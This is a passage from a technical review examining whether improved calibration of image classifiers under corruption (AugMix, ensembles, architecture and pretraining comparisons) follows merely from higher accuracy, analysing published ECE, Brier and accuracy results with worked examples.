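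First, confidence can fall without AugMix. Qin and colleagues also trained a network with RandAug, which applies one random operation to each picture, does no mixing and uses no consistency loss. By the same calculation, its mean confidence fell by at least 25.1 points.

Second, the steady result compares one system with itself at different severities, whereas the by-product claim compares two training methods on the same images. AugMix's calibration could stay steady across severities even if its advantage over standard training at each severity came from higher accuracy. Testing this would require the mean confidence of both methods at every severity. The ensemble complicates the comparison further because averaging several networks itself changes confidence.

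Third, RMS calibration error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A system that is underconfident by 5 points on clean images and overconfident by 5 points at the highest severity has the same calibration error in both cases, although its confidence fell by 10 points less than its accuracy did.

AugMix's calibration was less steady in later measurements of single networks. Qin and colleagues found that its ECE got worse as severity increased, on both CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found that its RMS calibration error roughly doubled, from 4.5% on clean ImageNet images to 9.2% on ImageNet-C, though it stayed below the baseline's 5.6% and 12.0%. Besides not being ensembles, these networks were trained differently from the original ones. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left out the consistency loss because it needs at least three times the memory,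 and Qin and colleagues used one augmentation chain instead of three.

### Whether the consistency loss matters

The AugMix paper reports classification error for parts of the method separately. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, error was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with one random chain of operations per picture. Adding the consistency loss to the single chain lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. The paper reports no calibration error for these versions, so the results do not show whether the consistency loss affects confidence separately from accuracy.

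Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained networks with AugMix but without its consistency loss. On CIFAR-10-C, this lowered classification error from 26.4% to 12.4% and RMS calibration error from 22.7% to 9.4%, so most of the calibration gain does not depend on the loss. It is unclear whether the loss adds a little more, because the original AugMix experiments and these later ones used Wide ResNets of different widths.

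### Later measurements of AugMix

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) tested AugMix in ensembles of four Wide ResNets. Its results give much tighter bounds on the change in confidence than the original table, because the calibration errors are smaller and are reported as ECE, which is never larger than the RMS error. The table below applies the same arithmetic to both these results and those of Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues. The baseline is the same network or ensemble without AugMix, and all figures are percentages.

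| Study and test set | Accuracy, baseline → AugMix | Calibration error, baseline → AugMix | Possible mean confidence, baseline (own arithmetic) | Possible mean confidence, AugMix (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C, ensembles | 76.8 → 89.5 | 9.8 → 3.3 (ECE) | 67.0 to 86.6 | 86.2 to 92.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C, ensembles | 54.1 → 68.2 | 13.8 → 6.7 (ECE) | 40.3 to 67.9 | 61.5 to 74.9 |
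| Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 73.6 → 87.6 | 22.7 → 9.4 (RMS) | 50.9 to 96.3 | 78.2 to 97.0 |
| Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, ImageNet-C̄ | 39.0 → 43.5 | 20.7 → 15.0 (RMS) | 18.3 to 59.7 | 28.5 to 58.5 |
| Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, ImageNet-R | 36.2 → 38.3 | 19.7 → 13.2 (RMS) | 16.5 to 55.9 | 25.1 to 51.5 |

The first row is the most informative. Its two ranges overlap only between 86.2% and 86.6%, so AugMix either raised the ensemble's mean confidence on corrupted images or left it almost unchanged. AugMix therefore cannot have improved calibration by lowering the ensemble's overall confidence. The whole gain came from accuracy rising more than confidence, as the by-product claim predicts.

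This agrees with the explanation from Wen and colleagues, who expected AugMix not to reduce confidence because it changes images without changing their labels. In their plots of confidence against accuracy, AugMix ensembles were not underconfident on clean test images. In the same study, AugMix raised the ensemble's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 82.7% to 84.2% but worsened its calibration, with ECE rising from 2.1% to 5.1%.

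On ImageNet-R, by contrast, AugMix raised accuracy by only 2.1 points but lowered RMS calibration error by 6.5 points. This dataset contains drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so it tests a change of style, not corruption. An accuracy gain that small can't reduce an evenly overconfident network's error that much unless confidence also falls. Mean confidence could have stayed the same or risen only if the baseline's was already at or below 51.5%, which would require its overconfidence to be spread very unevenly over the bins. On ImageNet-C̄ the calibration gain (5.7 points) was also larger than the accuracy gain (4.5 points), but the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

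AugMix's effect on confidence may therefore depend on how much accuracy it adds. On CIFAR-10-C it removes more than half the mistakes, an accuracy gain large enough to account for the entire calibration gain. On ImageNet it corrects few mistakes, but calibration still improves.

### Calibration error that AugMix leaves behind

AugMix's accuracy gain does not remove all the overconfidence on corrupted images. Qin and colleagues kept AugMix's altered pictures and changed only the labels that the network trains on. After each pass through the training data, their method, AutoLabel, checks whether the network is overconfident on held-out pictures altered to the same degree. If it is, AutoLabel lowers the probability that the training label gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.5% and ECE fell from 10.9% to 4.2%.

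At most 1.2 points of that 6.7-point gain can come from higher accuracy, and the rest must come from changes in confidence. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of more than two.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) starts from NoisyMix, a relative of Mixup, and adds an objective that trains the network against unfavourable shifts in the data. On CIFAR-10-C, this lowered ECE from 20.76% to 7.77% while accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell from 21.88% to 12.95% and accuracy fell by 0.14 points. The 13-point calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C is nearly as large as the 14.5-point gain in the original AugMix table, which came with a 16.5-point rise in accuracy, although the two papers use different calibration measures.

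## Comparisons of many architectures on corrupted images

The AugMix experiments change the training method and keep the architecture the same. Other studies compare large collections of trained networks to see whether the more accurate ones are also better calibrated. This tests the statistical reading of the by-product claim, that a network's accuracy fully predicts its calibration. The most detailed such study on corrupted images, by Minderer and colleagues (2021), found evidence both for and against it.

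### The 180-model study

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 networks from 16 families, each a group of networks that share a design and differ mainly in size. They used 79 sets of images, 75 of which make up ImageNet-C. The other four are the clean ImageNet images, ImageNetV2 (a newer test set collected by the same procedure), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions), and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 performs poorly on them).

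The paper describes eight of the families:

| Family | Design | Training before or besides ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional (small filters slide over the picture) | None |
| BiT | Convolutional, large ResNets | Large labelled datasets |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media pictures, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | Convolutional, ResNets | Pictures without labels |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | Self-training |
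| ViT | Vision Transformer | Large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple fully connected layers, no convolutions | Large labelled datasets |
| CLIP | ResNet or ViT | Pictures paired with text |

Every network trained on ImageNet except CLIP, which classified the pictures from the class names alone.

Minderer and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to fit a temperature for each network. They tested on the other 40,000 and on corrupted copies of those images. Their standard measure was ECE with 100 bins of 400 predictions each, and they checked the results with other versions of the measure, 28 in all.

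They report every main result before and after temperature scaling, because overall over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between networks and make trends in calibration misleading. For example, the NoisyStudent networks seemed to become better calibrated as corruption increased, but only because they were underconfident on clean images.

### Correlation across severities

Both classification error and ECE generally rose with severity, and the two were strongly correlated in every family. To show this, Minderer and colleagues plotted one point for each combination of network and test set. For some families, a power law fitted the points well:

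$$\text{ECE} = a \cdot (\text{classification error})^k$$

The constants $a$ and $k$ differ between families. With $a = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, for example, a classification error of 30% corresponds to an ECE of 1.8%, and doubling the error to 60% quadruples the ECE to 7.2%. ResNeXt-WSL followed such a curve especially closely. Minderer and colleagues interpret the two constants as describing a family's calibration independently of any one dataset.

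This is the strongest evidence in the study for the by-product claim, but it combines two correlations. A given network has higher classification error and ECE on more corrupted images, and a more accurate network has a lower ECE on the same images. Only the correlation across networks bears on the by-product claim. The plots pool all 75 corrupted test sets, and differences between the images probably account for most of the spread. Two ViT networks in the paper differ by 7.6 points in classification error on clean images, while corruption raised the error of older networks by about 40 points.

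The two correlations can be far apart. In an invented example, network B has both higher accuracy and higher ECE than network A at every severity.

| Severity | A: classification error | A: ECE | B: classification error | B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 6% | 36% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% | 46% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 10% | 56% | 11% |

Network B is the worse calibrated of the two at every severity, although the correlation of 0.95 between classification error and ECE over all ten points might, on its own, lead a reader to expect the opposite.

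### Correlation across networks at one severity

Minderer and colleagues also plotted each severity separately, so networks can be compared on the same images. On clean images, the larger networks in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. At high severities, the larger networks in most families were still more accurate, but also better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. In the three best families, classification error and ECE both rose more slowly with severity for the larger networks, though ECE changed much less than classification error.

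So within a family, higher accuracy went with slightly worse calibration on clean images and better calibration on badly corrupted ones. One possible explanation is the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling removes most of the overall gap on clean images, so higher accuracy can't improve calibration much there. Under corruption, most of the networks became increasingly overconfident, so a network that loses less accuracy has a smaller gap unless its confidence also stays higher. This explanation relies on the arithmetical effect, but it is untested because Minderer and colleagues didn't report mean confidence at each severity.

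The pattern on clean images is less secure than the one on corrupted images. Its direction varies between model families, and for BiT it also depends on the number of bins. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers on clean images. Accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated within each family, but the sign of the correlation differed between families. As networks became larger and more accurate, ECE got worse in DLA, a convolutional family, and improved in XCiT, a transformer family.

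More recent networks also break the pattern across severities. Hekler and colleagues found that the current networks they studied become better calibrated under corruption, while older ones become worse calibrated.

### Different calibration at equal accuracy

Minderer and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, model families followed separate curves of ECE against classification error, so accuracy did not fully predict calibration. At any given accuracy, ViT networks were better calibrated than BiT networks on clean images, and SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL were worse calibrated than ResNets trained on ordinary labels. Making a BiT network larger or smaller moved it along the BiT curve but never onto the ViT curve.

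In one comparison, a ResNeXt-WSL network had a classification error 3 points lower than ViT-B/32, but its ECE was 3 points higher.

Under corruption, the calibration of ViT and MLP-Mixer worsened more slowly than that of the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. The networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration were the same on clean ImageNet and on the three test sets with natural changes.

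Minderer and colleagues then tested whether the amount of pretraining data explained the differences, comparing BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently raised accuracy, especially in larger networks, but ECE after temperature scaling changed little in the smaller network and showed no clear trend in the larger one.

| Network | ECE, 1.3M images | ECE, 12.8M images | ECE, 300M images |
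|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

Training length differed between these datasets, so Minderer and colleagues also varied dataset size and training length separately. The amount of data had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one comparison of BiT-R101x3 networks, it lowered classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

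On clean images, accuracy can rise by several points without any gain in calibration. But part of the constant 1.8% is probably measurement bias. With 400 predictions per bin, even a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.6 points in a bin where it is right 80% of the time, and about 0.9 points where it is right 95% of the time. This bias could hide a true improvement of a few tenths of a point. The experiment also used only clean images, so it doesn't show that extra accuracy from pretraining leaves calibration unchanged on corrupted ones.

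Later results on pretraining differ from those for BiT. A 2025 paper by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, which shares the title *Beyond Accuracy* with the satellite-image study, compared matched sets of networks trained on ImageNet alone or on the larger ImageNet-21k. Their calibration measure combines ECE with a variant that adapts its bins to the data, so its values can't be compared with the ECEs above. With the larger dataset, the measure fell from 0.0048 to 0.0026 in convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 in transformers, while accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. The BiT results come from temperature-scaled networks of a single family, which may explain the difference. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found that, under natural changes in the images, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

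Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, and speculated that avoiding convolutions helps. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) disputed this in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They added ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that borrows design features from transformers, and used networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On clean images, the most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than the most accurate transformer. Under natural shifts, neither type was consistently better calibrated.

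*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives some support to the original finding. It compares a ViT with a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet images, with brightness raised or lowered by up to 50%. The ViT was better calibrated at every brightness by one measure, which is based on how often each label is correct given the probabilities the network assigns. By a second measure, the better-calibrated network varied with brightness.

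This disagreement is about what causes the differences between networks. The statistical form of the by-product claim fails if equally accurate networks differ in calibration for any reason, whether architecture or training.

### Removing accuracy from the Brier score

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood do not use bins, so they avoid the binning bias that affects ECE. However, both depend so heavily on accuracy that comparing the networks directly on either score would mostly rank them by accuracy.

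Minderer and colleagues therefore worked out each network's residual calibration from a straight-line fit. With $x_i$ for the classification error of network $i$ and $y_i$ for its Brier score or negative log-likelihood on the same test set,

$$\text{residual}_i = y_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i)$$

Suppose the fitted line is 0.02 + 1.3 × classification error. It predicts a Brier score of 0.28 for a network with an error of 20%. If the network's actual score is 0.26, its residual is −0.02, so its Brier score is better than its accuracy predicts.

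The residuals separated clearly by family, in largely the same way as they did for ECE, whereas they would have been small and patternless if accuracy explained everything. In most cases, the largest MLP-Mixer and ViT networks remained among those that no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration. Minderer and colleagues also plotted residuals for ImageNet-C at each severity, so these plots, unlike the power laws, compare networks on images of equal difficulty.

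The method has two weaknesses as a test of calibration. First, a residual also includes differences in refinement, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two networks are both right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. One always reports 80% confidence, and the other reports 100% on half of the images and 60% on the rest. Their Brier scores, computed on the predicted class only, are 0.16 and 0.12. The second network has the better residual, although ECE is zero for both.

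The other weakness is that the fit assumes a linear relation. If the true relation is curved, as the power laws suggest for ECE, the most and least accurate networks can get large residuals just because the line fits badly at its ends. A residual also depends on which other networks the researchers included, since adding a new family would move the line for all the others.

### What better calibration is worth to a user

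When one network is more accurate and another is better calibrated, a user has to choose. Minderer and colleagues compared such pairs on selective prediction, the setting in which a user can decline a prediction for a fixed penalty. A wrong prediction that the user accepts costs more than a declined one. The average cost per image is

$$\text{cost} = r \cdot c_{\text{decline}} + e \cdot c_{\text{wrong}},$$

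where $r$ is the share of images the user declines and $e$ is the share that the user accepts and the network gets wrong. If declining costs 1 and an accepted mistake costs 10, a user who declines 30% of the images and accepts mistakes on another 2% pays 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 per image.

The more accurate network nearly always had the lower penalty. Beyond the BiT pair described earlier, Minderer and colleagues tested pairs from other families, pairs with different pretraining lengths, and one pair from different families, on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-R. In the ViT family, the larger network had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller one. The larger network had the lower penalty at every combination of penalty settings and share of predictions declined that they tried. Across all the pairs, the better-calibrated network had the lower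 penalty in only a few cases, when the user declined a very high share of predictions.

In most of these pairs, the accuracy difference is several times the calibration difference. The fairest test is ResNeXt-WSL against ViT-B/32, because ResNeXt-WSL is 3 points more accurate and ViT-B/32 is 3 points better calibrated. ResNeXt-WSL was still the better choice in most practical settings.

However, the analysis provides little evidence about overconfidence, because it compares costs at a fixed share of declined predictions. A user who declines the least confident 30% needs only the order of the confidences, so lowering every confidence without changing that order would change ECE but not the cost. In an example from Galil and colleagues, one model predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy and always reports 95% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Another is right only 40% of the time but reports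 60% confidence when right and 40% when wrong, so its ECE is 0.40. A user who declines 60% of the predictions never accepts a mistake from the second model, but accepts mistakes from the first on 2% of all cases.

By contrast, a clinic that sends every scan below 80% confidence to a doctor relies on the confidence level itself. Minderer and colleagues did not test such a fixed threshold, and they did not run the cost analysis on ImageNet-C.

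### Larger collections, tested on clean images

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the largest collection, 117,702 convolutional networks from NATS-Bench, a public library for research on automated network design. The collection consists of 39,234 designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. In 6,466 of the designs, the connections inside a repeated block vary. The other 32,768 share the same block and differ in layer widths.

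On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were better calibrated among those with more than 90% accuracy, but not across all 6,466 designs with varying connections. They checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated among the 1,000 most accurate designs but showed no correlation among the top 4,000.

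One likely reason is that a very inaccurate network can have a low ECE, as a ten-class network with random weights can. Some designs in the library replace many of the block's connections with an operation that passes nothing on, so they may learn little. The 90% cut-off removes such networks.

AugMix and competing methods score between about 70% and 90% on CIFAR-10-C, below the range in which Tao and colleagues found the correlation. The correlation may still hold there, because the networks Tao and colleagues tested have low accuracy due to their design, while the AugMix networks lose accuracy because the images are corrupted.

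A design's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 also had little relation to its rank on CIFAR-100 and none to its rank on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative. The appendices of *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* report a similar result for 11 transformers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares networks trained on 1% and on 75% of the data in a study of satellite images. The Kendall correlation between the 1% and 75% rankings is 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for calibration. If calibration followed accuracy, the calibration ranking should be about as stable as the accuracy ranking.

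On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE rank before temperature scaling was almost unrelated to its rank after scaling. A study that uses raw ECE and one that uses scaled ECE can therefore reach different conclusions about which networks are well calibrated, even if they test the same ones.

Tao and colleagues measured ECE only on clean test images, so their benchmark cannot show whether accuracy predicts calibration under corruption. It does include accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by four corruptions, including snow, shot noise and glass blur, and a score for how well a network's outputs separate clean images from ones with Gaussian noise. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, those with higher accuracy on corrupted images also had lower ECE on clean ones. Most of these correlations disappeared when less accurate designs were included.

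Hesse and colleagues also measured calibration on clean images only, across 326 ImageNet networks. Their paper is inconsistent about whether calibration is related to accuracy. In one passage they report that more accurate networks had lower calibration error, in agreement with Minderer and colleagues. Later they list the only qualities that had a statistically significant correlation with calibration error, and the list includes neither accuracy nor corruption robustness, which they define as the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps on ImageNet-C.

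## Ensembles against single models of equal accuracy

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, usually improve both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. As with AugMix, it is therefore unclear whether the calibration gain merely follows the accuracy gain. Unlike most augmentations, however, ensembles have been tested against single networks that perform equally well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison.

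### Ensembles in the 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet. They tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, covering 16 corruption types at five severities. Each ensemble had ten networks with different random starting weights. The other methods included temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the results.

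The ensembles were the most accurate under corruption. At low severity most methods had a similarly low ECE, and at higher severities the ensembles had the lowest. The table gives quartiles of ECE, in percent, over the corrupted versions.

| Test images | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
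| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling corrects no predictions, yet on CIFAR-10 it takes the median ECE most of the way from the single network's to the ensemble's. At the upper quartile it falls well short, since Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images. (These comparisons are approximate, since the median for one method may come from a different corruption than the median for another.)

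The ensemble's remaining advantage could come from its higher accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tested a related explanation, that an ensemble is better calibrated just because it has more parameters. They trained single networks with twice as many filters, and these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated at medium to high severity. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the parameters, while an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many. More importantly, because the wider networks were no more accurate at those severities, the experiment cannot show how well calibrated a single network as accurate as the ensemble would be.

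### What averaging does to confidence

Averaging affects confidence directly. If $M$ networks each give class $k$ a probability $p_i^{(k)}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{(k)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_k p_i^{(k)}.$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only if the members share a top class. Suppose one network assigns an image a 90% probability of frog and 10% of toad, and another assigns 30% and 70%. The ensemble predicts frog with 60% confidence, although its members' confidences average 80%.

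An ensemble's mean confidence therefore never exceeds the average of its members' mean confidences. If the members are overconfident and the ensemble is also more accurate, both changes shrink the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Augmentation does not guarantee that confidence won't rise. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix either raised the mean confidence of one set of ensembles or left it almost unchanged.

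Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as $U = 1 - \sum_k (p^{(k)})^2$, which is zero when one class gets all the probability. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

$$U(\text{ensemble}) = \text{average } U \text{ of the members} + \text{variance of the members' probabilities}$$

In the frog example this is 0.48 = 0.30 + 0.18. The variance, 0.18, measures how much the members disagree. It also equals the members' average full Brier score minus the ensemble's, a difference the paper prints with the opposite sign. If the picture is a frog, the members score 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50, and the ensemble scores 0.32, which is 0.18 lower.

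Abe and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble disagree more on shifted images because each member is less certain on them. They tested ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each of five networks. When they compared clean and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same. This counts against what was a common explanation for the success of ensembles, that the members' extra disagreement on unfamiliar images gives users a warning that no single network can.

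This result was less consistent on synthetic corruptions than on natural shifts. In a few cases, such as a DenseNet-169 ensemble under severe Gaussian noise, disagreement rose considerably even at equal member uncertainty.

### One larger network in place of four

In their most direct control, Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a network of the same depth with wider layers. The ensemble classified 94.26% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the single network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, the ensemble scored 86.10% and the single network 86.26%.

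The ensemble and the larger network also had nearly identical Brier scores. For each image, Abe and colleagues then calculated how much each model improved on one ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance, so the larger network improved on mostly the same images as the ensemble.

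This comparison matches models on accuracy, but it uses the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. Two models with equal accuracy and equal Brier scores can still have different calibration errors if a difference in refinement offsets the difference in calibration. Neither test set contains synthetic corruptions.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives one theoretical reason for the match. It proves that an infinitely large ensemble of random-feature regressors, which learn only their final layer, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The theorem covers infinite regression models, so it doesn't determine how confident a finite classifier should be.

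### Testing ensembles against the trend for single networks

The larger experiment used a trend across many networks instead of matched pairs. Earlier robustness research found that a network's accuracy on clean images almost determines its accuracy on shifted ones. A model is called effectively robust if it does better on shifted images than this relation predicts. Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles are effectively robust.

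They took 137 CIFAR-10 networks covering 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained or collected. They also trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10, used five copies of each of three architectures on ImageNet, and built ensembles from four copies of the same architecture. For mixed-architecture ensembles, they drew four networks at random from a group with similar clean accuracy.

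Abe and colleagues plotted each performance measure on clean images against the same measure on shifted images. The ensembles followed the same trend as single networks on classification error, negative log-likelihood, Brier score and RMS calibration error. So did mixed ensembles and single networks that imitate ensembles, including those using Monte Carlo dropout. They concluded that an ensemble's results on shifted images are what one would expect from a better single network.

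### What the calibration plot compares

The calibration plot shows RMS calibration error on clean images against RMS calibration error on shifted images. Accuracy is on neither axis, so the result concerns whether calibration on clean images predicts calibration on shifted images, not the by-product claim that accuracy predicts calibration.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be:

| Model | Accuracy, shifted images | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, shifted |
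|---|---|---|---|
| Large single network | 80% | 4% | 12% |
| Ensemble | 80% | 2% | 6% |

The ensemble and the single network of equal accuracy both have three times as much error on shifted data as on clean data, so the ensemble has no effective robustness. It is still twice as well calibrated as the single network.

The strength of the trend also matters. Abe and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in shifted performance that the fitted line explains, for all models together:

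| Shift | Classification error | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

On ImageNet, clean calibration explains only 11% of the variation in shifted calibration, and the points split into two groups by architecture. The trend among single networks is too weak to show whether ensembles depart from it. The CIFAR-10 trend is much stronger, but its regression includes only 54 single networks, compared with 380 ensembles. The regression statistics for CIFAR-10.1 are identical to those for CINIC-10, apparently by mistake, so they add no evidence.

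The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Abe and colleagues left ECE out of this test because a network's clean ECE did little to predict its shifted ECE. When they plotted it anyway, ensembles did somewhat better than the trend on CIFAR-10.1. On the other two pairs of datasets, ensembles and single networks mostly overlapped.

### How much of the evidence comes from corrupted images

Abe and colleagues report their trend tests on synthetic corruptions in an appendix. The tests cover four ImageNet-C corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise) at severities 1, 3 and 5, or 12 of the 75 standard test sets. They plot the results without fitted statistics. They note that single networks can stray from a clear line under severe corruption, but that ensembles and single networks still overlap heavily.

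Heavy overlap between ensembles and single networks is weaker evidence than a comparison at matched accuracy. If accuracy and calibration vary widely among networks, the two groups would still overlap even if every ensemble were a few points better calibrated than an equally accurate single network.

The main text also refers readers to the appendix for CIFAR-10-C, but the trend plots there cover only CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C appears in the analysis of disagreement instead. The study therefore does not test the trend on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark where AugMix made its largest gains.

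### The gain over an ensemble's own members

Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their own members. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable, if compute-intensive, way to improve a network, partly because a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and five random seeds per experiment. Their comparison included BatchEnsemble, a substitute for an ensemble that uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the members disagree.

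| Method | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, severity 5 | ECE, clean | Disagreement, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 32.3% | 3.4% | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 30.8% | 3.2% | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 25.1% | 2.1% | 0.088 |
| Ensemble | 57.5% | 20.6% | 0.7% | 0.176 |

The ensemble was 1.7 points more accurate than the single network, and its ECE was 11.7 points lower. If both were overconfident in every bin, which is likely at this severity, mean confidence was 88.1% for the single network and 78.1% for the ensemble. In that case, higher accuracy explains only about a seventh of the calibration gain.

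The ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 4.5 points in ECE, well beyond the reported margins of error. Accuracy does not explain the difference in ECE, but the greater disagreement among the ensemble's members may. These results do not contradict the trend that Abe and colleagues found, because the ensemble was also better calibrated on clean images. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test a larger single network, so their results don't show whether one would have closed the gap.

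*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reports a similar result for a type of ensemble that takes less compute and is made by adding random noise to network weights. This ensemble performed about as well as a standard one on CIFAR-10-C, but on clean CIFAR images the two differed more in calibration than in accuracy.

Lower confidence improves calibration only when the members are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging typically harms calibration if the members are calibrated or underconfident, as networks trained with Mixup often are. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes correcting this by fitting one shared temperature for the whole ensemble on held-out data.

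The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles of approximate Bayesian models on realistic changes in the data. The ensembles were almost always less overconfident than a single model, but not necessarily better calibrated. On text classification with transformers, they were almost never better. For image classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues still counted ensembling among the most effective methods in 2025.

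### Finding an equally accurate baseline for an augmentation

The same control would work for an augmentation, by comparing a network trained with it to one trained without it that is equally accurate on the same corrupted images. If the augmented network still has lower calibration error, higher accuracy can't be the reason.

Matching accuracy is harder for an augmentation than for an ensemble. An ensemble's accuracy on clean images nearly determines its accuracy on shifted ones, so a single network that matches it on clean images will nearly match it on shifted images too. AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images far more than on clean ones, so researchers would have to match its accuracy on the corrupted images, preferably at each severity.

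A larger network trained without AugMix may not be accurate enough to match one trained with it. AugMix greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, whereas Ovadia and colleagues found no accuracy gain from doubling a network's width at medium to high severity. Researchers could instead weaken the AugMix network, by making it smaller or stopping its training early, until it is only as accurate as the best network trained without AugMix. Size and training length can also affect calibration, so a result that holds for both methods would be more convincing than one from a single matched pair.

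With enough ordinary networks, researchers do not need exact accuracy matches. They can fit the trend of calibration against accuracy across the ordinary networks, then measure how far the augmented networks deviate from it, using the same corrupted images for both. This keeps the design Abe and colleagues used but puts accuracy on the horizontal axis.

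## Mixup, label smoothing and other methods that lower confidence

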